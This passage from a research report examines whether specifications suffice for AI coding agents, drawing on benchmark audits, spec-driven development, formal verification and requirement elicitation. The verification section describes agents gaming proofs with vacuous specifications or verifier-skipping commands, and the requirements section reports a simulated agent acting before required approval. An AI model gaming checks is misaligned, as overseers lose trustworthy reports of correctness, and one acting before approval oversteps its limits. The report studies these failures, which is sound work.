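
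| Decision | Who or what can settle it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Names of functions and database tables | The agent | Users never see them |
| Layout of the reset page | The agent | Any clear layout works, and existing pages show the style |
| How to generate the secret code in the link | The agent, within limits | Any method works if attackers can't guess the code |
| Whether a link works more than once | Security convention | Anyone who later found the email could take over the account |
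| Whether the page reveals that an address has an account | Security convention | Strangers could find out who the customers are |
| How long the link lasts | The product's owner | A short limit is safer, but some emails arrive late |
| Whether a reset signs the user out on other devices | The product's owner | It removes an intruder but interrupts the user's work |
| How to help users who have also lost their email account | The product's owner | Somebody has to check their identity |
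| Whether users who sign in through their employer can reset a password here | The product's owner | The answer may depend on a contract |

The agent can decide the first three freely, as long as no other program relies on the names. It shouldn't choose freely on the next two, but a competent engineer would know the answers, so the specification may not need to give them. This supports the reply to Gonzalez.

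The last four need a person's decision, though not all immediately. An agent could set the link to expire after an hour, report the choice and let the owner change it later. A wrong guess about identity checks is more serious because it could let an impostor into someone's account.

Wu and colleagues found that agents don't reliably apply security conventions that the specification leaves out. It is therefore risky to omit a rule on the assumption that any competent engineer would know it.

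It also takes expertise to recognise which choices can be left to the agent. Suppose sending the email takes half a second, and the program does this before displaying a confirmation page but skips it for unknown addresses. The page has the same wording in both cases, but an attacker can tell which addresses belong to customers by timing the response. The order of the two steps therefore breaks a security rule, even though it looks like something an agent could decide freely.

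Panchekha, who has worked on formal specifications of web page layouts, argues that most programs have many specifications at different levels. The one-line requirement for a password reset describes what a user who has forgotten their password needs. The feature also needs a specification of what an attacker must not be able to do, and another of what the support staff will handle.

### What specifications leave out in practice

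The best measurements of missing details come from coding benchmarks that pair a written task with hidden tests. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, looked for tests that depend on a name, file path or exact text that the task description doesn't give. For the bill splitter, a hidden test might call a function named `split_bill` when the instructions only asked for a function that splits a bill. An agent that named its function `divide_bill` would fail, even if the function worked correctly.

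Ding audited the 98 graded milestones in SWE-Milestone and found that 25 had at least one test that depended on a name or path an agent could not have inferred. Project parts with such a dependency failed in 80.6 percent of runs, while comparable parts without one failed in 48.4 percent.

The two groups might also differ in difficulty, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the missing names caused the extra failures. Ding's more direct check supports that explanation. Removing a single hidden name from the reference solution stopped the tests for that part from compiling in 126 of 128 cases.

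Removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of the agents. On four other benchmarks, the share of tasks with such gaps seemed to depend on how people had prepared the tasks. It was a third or more where the specifications were release notes or summaries written by language models, and almost zero where the benchmark's creators had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests. People can therefore avoid most missing names with enough care, which gives the claim some support. Names and paths are also the easiest details to write down, and a specification at level 2 of the four-level scale should already include them.

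Careful readers can still miss gaps. Three experts reviewed each task before it entered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes and other changes from Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit of 138 hard tasks mentioned earlier. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 percent, or about 82 tasks. These make up 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

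In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the task description. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

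Some models may have filled such gaps from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned an unstated parameter that it associated with a release of Django, a web framework. It couldn't fill gaps from memory in a company's private software.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken. In one task, the instructions showed one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests required two. The specification was complete on this point but contradicted the tests.

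These rates probably overstate the problem for a carefully written specification. Most of the descriptions began as messages between people on the same project who could ask one another questions. The benchmark reviewers' experience is more relevant, because a team that has checked its own specification may also wrongly believe it is complete.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used a stricter procedure. A specification had to describe all the publicly relevant behaviour a competent engineer would need to pass the hidden tests, without dictating the program's internal design. Three models from different developers compared each specification with the existing code and the hidden tests. All three had to accept the same text, and 4,404 specifications met this standard. But unlike a team specifying a new product, the writers and reviewers could see the tests, so they knew in advance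 which details would matter.

Adding detail to a specification also has drawbacks. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) points out that including names from a finished program in a benchmark's specification can reveal design decisions the agent was supposed to make. Outside benchmarks, a specification that names every internal function leaves the agent less to decide, but someone has to design those functions first.

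Agents also overlook details that the specification does contain. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents add features to a program in stages. In some cases, the hidden tests couldn't compile because of a fault in the agent's code, often a missing name. Of the missing names, 44.1 percent appeared in the current specification and 30.5 percent in an earlier one, so better specifications could have supplied at most about a quarter of them. Longer specifications may just add more details for agents to overlook.

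Official documentation isn't a complete specification either. Vetto notes that four leading agents on ProgramBench spent 23 to 34 percent of their actions running the original program to learn how it behaved.

### When a free choice becomes a requirement

Suppose the restaurant's website lists dishes by price, and the specification doesn't cover the order of dishes with the same price. The first version happens to keep them in the order the staff entered them. The staff notice this and start entering the daily special first, so that it appears above other dishes at that price. A year later, an agent installs a faster sorting routine that doesn't preserve that order. The new version meets the specification and passes every test, but the special moves down the page and fewer people buy it.

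When the website was new, equally priced dishes could be listed in any order. The staff came to rely on the order they saw, which made it a requirement, but nobody updated the specification because nobody had made a decision. Engineers call this Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. It holds that with enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour they can observe, regardless of the documentation.

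If each of n users independently has a probability q of relying on a certain detail, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at one in 10,000:

- For 100 users, the chance is about 1 percent.
- For 10,000 users, it is about 63 percent.
- For 100,000 users, it is above 99.99 percent.

*The Specification Spectrum* points out that programmers rarely read the libraries they use and instead work from short instructions, a few function descriptions and many unwritten assumptions. An update can break those assumptions within days. Brooks observes that people who find a program useful try it on tasks at the edge of its original purpose or beyond it.

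A specification that was complete at release can therefore become incomplete even if nobody changes the software. Agents have the most freedom with a new program that nobody uses yet and the least with an old, popular one, although they can run the old program to see what it does.

### Writing the specification first

Many teams now use spec-driven development, which Thoughtworks' *Spec-driven development* describes as one of the most important practices to emerge in 2025. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) compared three tools labelled this way, Kiro, spec-kit and Tessl, and found the definition still in flux. In a later Thoughtworks discussion, one speaker defined the practice as writing a well-defined specification during planning, before any coding, and then typically giving it to an agent to implement.

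The consultancy Sogeti distinguishes three degrees of strictness in how specifications are used. In the least strict, the specification only guides the agent, which suits early work whose requirements are still forming. In the second, it acts as a contract, and automated checks reject code that doesn't comply. Sogeti recommends this for most long-lived or regulated software. In the strictest, agents generate all the code from the specification and nobody edits it by hand. Sogeti considers this suitable for repetitive, well-tested work with little ambiguity, but riskier for the complex production systems that the strong claim is about, where a slightly wrong specification does more harm.

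Teams also have to decide whether to maintain the specification once the feature is built. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) recommends a "spec-first" approach for prototypes and one-off features, in which the team writes a specification, builds the feature and then treats the code as the main record. The specification may go out of date, but the team avoids the work of maintaining it.

Maintaining a specification is harder than it sounds. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Eisele (2026) changed a period in a shopping-cart policy from 30 to 90 days. Every requirement was still linked to its tests, and the tests still passed because nobody had changed what they checked. The specification and the tests no longer matched, but the links between them did not reveal the mismatch.

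Much of the published case for writing specifications first is indirect. Brandt, in *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development*, an article for the insurer GEICO, cites data from the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. With AI tools, developers completed 21 percent more tasks, but the time spent reviewing changes rose by 91 percent and bugs per developer rose by 9 percent. Better specifications might reduce these problems, but the data don't compare teams that write specifications first with teams that don't.

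*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence, though about small functions. In one experiment, models used vague instructions and neutral names to rewrite eight utilities from Python's standard library. Of 32 first versions, 15 were wrong when checked against the real functions. When the instructions named the library function, the models reproduced it almost perfectly.

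The researchers then compared two ways of testing these versions. Tests based on a specification detected all the faulty versions and rejected none of the correct ones. Tests that a model wrote without the specification, but with a reminder about unusual cases, detected 83 percent of the faults and rejected correct code 68 percent of the time. Across 36 tasks, the specification-based tests detected more faults on 14 and the same number on 22. If the two methods were equally good, the specification-based tests would do better on all 14 untied tasks in only about one in 16,000 experiments.

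This is good evidence that a specification prevents wrong guesses. But the correct behaviour of each standard-library function was already known, so the experiment leaves out the work of deciding what it should be. It also doesn't measure whether a team saves time overall.

Written instructions can also make agents' work worse. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents with and without a file of standing rules. Across 56 matched pairs of runs, the rules lowered the pass rate on hidden tests by an average of 7.7 percentage points (plausible range 2.6 to 13.4). Most of the loss came from one agent that applied a rule too broadly. Claude Code lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance. A rules file differs from a product specification, but an agent can misread a sentence in either.

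Berry and Wing (1984) gave an older explanation of why writing a specification helps. They noticed that two quite different methods had produced good software, writing a specification before the program and building a prototype before the program. In both cases, the people who wrote the final program were thinking carefully about the problem for the second time, and they suggested that this might matter more than anything else about either method.

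If they were right, a team could lose much of the benefit by having an agent draft the specification. Gonzalez suspects this happened with Symphony, whose specification reads like AI-written text and seems to have been written more for speed of delivery than for clarity. A team that skims such a document and approves it hasn't thought the problem through.

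## Does machine-checked proof settle whether a program meets its specification?

A mathematical proof can cover every input to a program, while a test suite tries only some. Someone first writes the requirement in logic, as a formal specification. A person or an agent then writes a proof that the code meets it, and a program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Nobody has to trust the proof's writer or read the proof, even if an agent produces a million lines of it, because the checker's small core, called the kernel, checks every step.

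Formal verification uses machine-checked proof to show that a program meets its specification. Lean and Rocq are languages for writing such proofs. In Dafny, and in Verus for Rust code, programmers write the specification next to the code, and an automatic solver does much of the proof.

### Sorting, written in logic

Let x be a list of whole numbers and y the list that a sorting program returns for it. The requirement "the output is in order" becomes:

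yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every pair of neighbours in y

The function that always returns an empty list still satisfies this, because it leaves no neighbours to compare, and a checker would accept the proof. The missing rule, that the items stay the same, takes some care to state:

- If y must have as many items as x, the program can return that many zeros.
- If y must also contain the same values as x, the program can turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 2.
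- If every value must occur exactly as often in y as in x, the gap closes. Together with the ordering rule, this allows only one output for each input.

One simple sorting method sets aside the first item, sorts the rest, and puts the item back before the first one that isn't smaller, or at the end if all are smaller. The method works for an empty list. If it works for every list of n items, it also works for every list of n + 1, because putting the item back keeps the list in order and adds exactly one copy of that item. By induction, it works for lists of any length.

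The specification doesn't cover speed, though, so a checker accepts both this method and faster ones. On a list in reverse order, this method makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 500 billion for a million items. Faster methods need about 20 million.

### How often agents succeed

| Benchmark | What the agent must do | Size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Restore missing proof hints in Dafny programs | 782 programs | 68% at release, about 86% later |
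| Vericoding benchmark | Write code and proof from a formal specification | More than 12,000 problems | 27% in Lean at release |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny, medium | Write verified solutions to programming-contest problems | 100 tasks | 52% |
| CLEVER | Write a formal specification from prose, then code and proof in Lean | 161 problems | Up to 96.2% where the problem was sound |

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports the release figures for DafnyBench and the vericoding benchmark. These figures are old, and the 68 percent is for Claude 3 Opus. DafnyBench is also the easiest of these tasks because the program and its specification already exist. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that the model only has to repair the annotations that let the verifier accept the program.

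CLEVER comes closer to testing the whole job, though its problems are the short ones from HumanEval. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three agent systems on it, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents wrote arguably valid specifications for up to 98.8 percent of the problems. Given a sound reference specification, they wrote programs and proved that they met it for up to 92.3 percent.

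The same audit found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, although the benchmark's creators had accepted every one. An agent that proved its code against one of these would get full marks for a faulty program. CLEVER also required an agent's specification to be provably equivalent to the reference, so an agent could fail by choosing a different defensible reading of the prose. The audit relied on agents, so some of the 80 may be disputable. However, the specifications were for very small functions, and people who knew formal logic well had checked them.

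The contest problems show that a verified program may still be unusable. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent system that produced verified programs for 52 of the 100 medium tasks. The researchers translated these into Python and ran the contest's own tests. Only six passed, while 44 ran out of time and two used too much memory. The translation probably made the programs slower, but the verifier did not check speed.

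*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) tests proving separately from programming. In its 159 test cases, agents receive existing Rust programs, many of them numerical, and must write proofs in Lean. Li and Wang identify organising a long proof and picking up knowledge specific to program verification as the two main difficulties for agents.

### From prose to a formal specification

Results on larger systems are less settled. TLA+ is a language for specifying systems whose parts run at the same time, such as a database spread over many machines. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tests language models on 205 TLA+ specifications and describes writing correct ones from prose as still difficult and slow. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports a more favourable result, though from only three systems, which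 is a very small sample. For these systems, which combine software with physical equipment, language models turned written requirements into correct formal queries and reliably filtered out requirements that could not be checked against the system's model.

An agent that writes both the specification and the proof can also make its own task too easy. It can leave out the guarantee, state one that is always true, or use a command that makes the verifier skip a step. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on how verified code generation fails, mentions automatic checks for all three, plus a language model that looks for other kinds of cheating. These checks would catch a guarantee such as "the output equals itself", but probably not a real but incomplete requirement such as "the output is in order".

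It is safer to fix the specification before the proving starts. Even then, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) notes that a successful check in Lean does not establish that the agent kept the intended statement. A check outside the proof has to compare the statement the agent proved with the intended one.

### Mathematics as a fully specified task

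In mathematics, the statement of a theorem is the whole requirement. A proof that Lean accepts meets it, and nobody minds if the proof is slow, ugly or impossible to modify. Agents have done very well under these conditions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a different route taken around a problem in one published argument.

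Some of this carries over to software. The checker identifies exactly where an agent's argument fails, so the agent can keep working without a person. Precise statements also make it possible to divide the work. When Anthropic had agents formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded on a platform that kept a graph of theorem statements, from which each agent could choose what to prove next. Each statement in that graph is a small, complete specification. A large program could be divided the same way if each component had a complete specification.

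The main difference appears when the requirement is wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a plausible attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a whole number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It therefore can't be proved, and the mistake is discovered as soon as someone tries.

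A proof often doesn't reveal that a software requirement is wrong. Mathematicians can't change the facts about numbers to suit a statement, but an agent can write a program to suit almost any requirement that doesn't contradict itself. An agent could prove that the bill splitter meets its specification for every possible bill, even though the specification makes the friend who had only a salad overpay.

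Even in mathematics, it can be laborious to check that a formal statement is the intended one. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considers the successful proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A successful proof is good evidence of this when the theorem is about objects mathematicians already knew, but it would be poor evidence that a new program's specification is right if the same agent wrote both the specification and the code.

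"Checked in Lean" can also cover less than a reader assumes. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, while the code covers only one of its corollaries. A company that advertises "verified" software could similarly mislead customers about how much has been proved without writing anything false.

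### Proofs about software that people use

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem. Most of the specification came from the libraries' existing fuzzing tests. The researchers restated what each test checks as a property of the compiled program, which must exit normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so even 100 billion fuzzing runs would try almost none of them.

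According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in the widely used library libexpat. This is strong evidence that agents can verify real code not designed for verification. But "does not crash" is a modest requirement, because a sorting program that always returned an empty list would meet it.

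In a more demanding case from the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof in Verus that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard version, behaves. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both, and the results agreed 99.95 percent of the time. The other 850 or so were known edge cases. The tests were still necessary because a proof can't establish that the formal description matches CPython's actual behaviour.

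Writing that account for Python is a large project. Andrews and Zhang explain in *Formalizing CPython* (2026) that the language has no precise written definition, so in practice its meaning is whatever CPython does. They had agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. Their 613,318 lines of Lean covered 16 percent of the program. The proofs led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

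Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about a program with much richer requirements, the compiled code of the library behind the Signal messaging app. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. An agent drafted the specifications with guidance from people, and other agents wrote the proofs, which counted only if Lean's kernel accepted them against the approved specification. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which consist of the specifications and a model of the processor. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proofs cover a program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

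Reviewing 26,000 lines is far easier than reviewing millions, but those lines are still more text than the source code of gotree, the bioinformatics toolkit that Claude rebuilt. At least the processor model can be reused for other programs.

### What a proof takes for granted

Every proof about a program assumes something about what lies underneath it. Fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run (kirancodes.me). Lean's kernel has also had a soundness bug, one that could let a false proof through, and Lean's creator published an account of it in August.

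Compilers are another weak point, because a faulty one can turn verified source code into a wrong program. One remedy is to verify the compiler. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. Another remedy is to prove properties of the compiled program directly, as Anthropic and DeepMind did. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the risk of compiler faults as a reason for working on code compiled for ordinary PC processors.

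Proofs at that level still rest on assumptions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proofs treat each library as part of a program that does one thing at a time, on a modelled RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. Most people run these libraries on other processors, from different compiled code. The proofs also leave out hardware faults. User behaviour is even harder to model, and a proof about Signal can't protect a user who reads a message aloud in public.

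A proof may also be about a model of the program rather than the program itself. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an experiment by Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who had Claude Opus 5.5 model one of Anthropic's developer tools in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. It produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run doesn't show whether the code is correct. In their view, proofs have become easier to produce, so the main difficulty is now writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. The results on CLEVER and Signal support this view.

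Many desirable qualities never enter the specification. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data gives back the original. That is an excellent guarantee against losing data, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it and save no space. People can add rules about size and speed, but "the screen should be easy to understand" has no obvious translation into logic.

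### Cost and current use

Few projects attempted verification in the past because it required years of expert effort. Anthropic's work on the 123 libraries took a few weeks. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company Succinct had Claude check the mathematics of a system called VEIL. The check took one to two times as long as writing the paper about VEIL, and it found a real bug. It also found a mistake in the part that people had to trust, which had weakened one of the theorems, although Claude had proved the stronger version anyway.

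Anthropic's proofs average about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Each proof applies to only one compiled version, so a security update means redoing at least some of the work. Checking a proof can also require powerful hardware. Xena describes running out of memory on the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

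Machine-checked proof is used in production mostly where requirements are exact and change slowly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* lists cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems as examples. Python includes verified cryptographic functions, and seL4, the core of an operating system, has proofs of its security.

Ordinary business software is further behind. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging site, with a server, a database and web pages, written in a language designed for proofs. The official test suites define what the site must do, and the author proved only a few properties. Most of the work was plain engineering that any language requires. The author calls the result "somewhat" ready for production.

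## Can agents work out requirements that nobody has written down?

The claim assumes that people have stated all the requirements before the agents start. If they haven't, an agent has to work out what the software should do by reading old records, studying the existing code or asking the people who know. In 2026, several research groups measured how well agents do this.

### A simulated company where colleagues hold the requirements

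*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated software company. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each on a different real project. The agent has 26 simulated colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what it needs, and it can search the company's records. It starts with a handoff note of about 200 words, and an average of six colleagues hold the deciding requirements, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026). The agent must collect the requirements, resolve contradictions between them, write the code, test it and hand it over. The benchmark then grades the result with hidden tests.

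If the project were the bill splitter, the note might be a request for "support for large parties". The manager would know about the service charge, and the accountant would know how to round it. An old chat message would contain a rate that the manager has since changed.

The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63 percent of the tests that check the new behaviour. But Opus 5.5 fully completed only 7 of the 101 assignments, and Astra completed 8.

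Both results can be true because one unmet requirement leaves an assignment incomplete, as one failed test does on ProgramBench. An agent with an independent 63 percent chance of meeting each of six requirements would meet all six only about 6 percent of the time (0.63⁶). *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap in a benchmark from the payments company Stripe, where agents scored 78.1 percent on average but passed every required check in only 29.4 percent of runs.

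Lei and colleagues also gave Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests the models passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but they didn't complete any more assignments. By the same arithmetic, they should have completed many more, about 24 percent (0.79⁶). This is probably because failures aren't independent, and most assignments contain something the agents get wrong even when they know the requirement.

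This second result counts against the claim, because Astra still fails more than nine assignments in ten with the missing condition restored. However, the agents didn't have the tests that graded them, and earlier benchmarks suggest that visible tests would have helped. There is also no human score for comparison. In *CoworkerBench*, a benchmark of office work, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) compared the closest earlier benchmarks and found that none reported how people would do in the agent's place.

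Records of the agents' work show that they were good at working out whom to ask but much worse at keeping track of which requirements they were still missing. Opus 5.5 sent 93 percent of its first questions to the right person, but obtained only 64 percent of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague promised an answer later, agents failed to ask again in about a third of cases, according to a Russian news item, *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач* (2026). Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31 percent failed their tests.

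### Short instructions and private code

Sometimes the missing details are in the code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark built from private production code that the company licensed from other businesses, so models can't have memorised the solutions from the internet. Memorisation was a concern with most of the whole-program benchmarks.

In one task, a billing service sends every invoice without tax. Some of its business customers set their own tax rate, some want an outside tax service to calculate the tax from the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt buyers pay no tax under any of these settings. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report the problem but still issue the invoice. The agent gets these rules in one dense paragraph and has to find out how the existing code represents them.

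Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the highest success rate, 38.8 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex with 33.8 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, also in Codex, came last of eight with 16.2 percent. The benchmark has only ten tasks. Each pairing of model and harness attempted every task eight times, so the top two succeeded in 31 and 27 of their 80 attempts. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck within a task, but they don't make ten tasks representative of company software. If a pairing went from never solving a task to always solving it, its score would rise by ten percentage points.

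Specific Labs describes its instructions as "slightly underspecified", and requires that an agent can reasonably discover anything the instructions leave out. Agents' low scores on these tasks are consistent with Cognition's remark that models struggle to infer what a user intends. But the tasks are also difficult in other ways, such as requiring changes across several services, so this weakness may not be the only cause of the low scores.

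### How much questions help

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, varied how much the agents knew, which makes the effect of missing requirements easier to see. They took 480 open-source programs, had an agent write a detailed requirements document for each, and then cut each document to a vague request about a twenty-fifth as long on average. The agent being tested can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions before and while it builds the program. The user is a language model that may give only prepared answers, so it can't invent new requirements.

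Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 38.2 percent of the tests after its questions uncovered 70 percent of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.5 uncovered 74 percent and passed 37.2 percent of the tests. At most 13 of each model's 480 programs passed every test. Newer models would probably score higher, but the experiments on the 50 smallest projects are more informative than the scores.

In one of them, agents received the short request with all the prepared answers attached, so they had nothing left to ask. Four of the six models did worse than with the original document, although both versions contained essentially the same requirements. These models evidently build less well from a list of separate answers than from a coherent description.

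In further experiments with one model, GLM-5.1, raising the limit from 8 questions to 16 increased its score from 22.9 to 37.4 percent. With 24 questions it uncovered more requirements, but its score fell to 34.4 percent. The largest improvement came from giving the agent example inputs and outputs in files it could run. It then passed 61.8 percent of the tests instead of 37.4, even though it uncovered slightly fewer of the hidden requirements. It could have obtained the same examples by asking, but would have had to turn the answers into tests itself. Visible tests probably also explain much of the gap between MirrorCode and ProgramBench.

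In *SWE-RPG*, Vaughan (2026) describes a benchmark that grades clarification, planning and coding separately, and calls implicit requirements the main bottleneck for coding agents. But SWE-CoWork and ICAE-Bench suggest a second bottleneck of similar importance, since agents that had all the requirements still failed to turn many of them into working code.

### When to ask and when to guess

An agent that asked about everything would take up too much of its users' time to be useful. In a simple model, a guess is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong guess takes effort *c* to correct, and a question takes effort *q* to answer. The agent should ask when *pc* is greater than *q*.

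In the password reset, the agent might have a 50 percent chance of choosing the wrong expiry time for the link, but changing it takes one minute, so a guess would waste half a minute on average. If asking takes ten minutes of the owner's time, the agent should guess and report what it chose. The agent might be 95 percent sure of the right identity check for users who have lost their email account. But if a mistake let impostors in and took 40 hours to clean up, a guess would waste two hours on average, so the agent should ask.

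The hard part for an agent is noticing that it is guessing. Barres and colleagues tested this in simulated workdays, where the tasks are technically easy and the difficulty comes from other people. In one task, the agent schedules programmes for a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a show in which an advertiser had bought time. The agent must not offer the advertiser another slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, waited in one of three runs and made the offer too early in the other two. In one of those two, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

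More reasoning fixes only some of these mistakes. Raising the models' effort settings cut failures to do something necessary by 30 percent, but cut failures to hold back by only 10 percent. The benchmark covers general office work, so the figures may differ for programming. But a coding agent that chooses an identity check without asking makes the same kind of mistake as the agent that offered the slot.

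### Requirements that arrive after the coding starts

Even with perfect questions, an agent can't uncover a requirement that the user hasn't thought of yet. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues looked for requirements that users added after the agent had begun to edit files, in 3,553 real sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. According to *The 2× Rework Tax* (Vaughan, 2026), they compared the moments when users added these requirements with similar moments in the same session when users didn't.

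In the five edits after a late requirement, agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of their own earlier code. The average after the comparison moments was 29.4 lines, so late requirements roughly doubled the amount of discarded code (plausible range 1.3 to 2.8 times). About three-quarters of the discarded lines had survived at least three earlier edits, so most of this was code the agent had settled on. The result is somewhat fragile, because with stricter matching the ratio fell to 1.66 and the plausible range just included no effect. Reformatted code and renamed files can also count as deletions.

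Writers who covered the study drew opposite lessons from it. The researchers classed 82 percent of the late requirements as preferences and only 16 percent as reactions to what the agent had built. Vaughan concludes that users could have stated most of the late requirements at the start, and recommends a rule that stops the agent from editing until the task lists its constraints. Pipeline Mag's *Requirements After the First Edit Cost Coding Agents Double* (2026) argues that many of these requirements didn't exist until users saw the code. The classification can't settle this, because a user may have held a preference all along or only just formed it. Agents should ask more questions first if Vaughan is right, but quickly build something for the user to react to if Pipeline Mag is.

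Evidence from longer projects favours the second view. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) traces requirements through real projects that took more than one session. In 33 of 40 later sessions, the developer substantively changed the requirements, and additions and replacements were much more common than clarifications. This fits Brooks's view that clients need to try a version of a product before they can specify it.

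Jiang and colleagues also ran two controlled experiments, each with 25 tasks. In the first, they told some agents about a constraint at the start and others only in a second round of work. In the second round, the late group discarded 9.3 lines on average and the early group 0.1, a difference that was almost inevitable because the early group had nothing new to deal with. Over both rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol discarded fewer lines when it was told late. The finished programs passed 95.0 percent of the tests when agents were told at the start and 92.9 percent when they were told later.

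In the second experiment, the researchers warned some agents that another constraint was coming. The warning changed the amount of discarded code by about a sixth of a line and had little effect on correctness. As Pipeline Mag points out, the warning was a single sentence, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a written specification or prove that warnings never help.

Late requirements therefore seem to increase the effort agents need more than they reduce correctness, at least when there is one constraint and the program is small. Agents do much worse when changes accumulate. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), they implemented 77.3 percent of newly revealed requirements at the first attempt. But when a stage of the project failed its checks, they fully repaired it within two revisions in only 15.4 percent of cases. Of the requirements they had already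 met, 11.4 percent failed a later check. *SWE-Shift* (2026) includes tasks in which a hidden constraint becomes visible while the agent is working. On these, 13 of 17 systems scored zero, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.2 percent.

### Agents as authors of requirements

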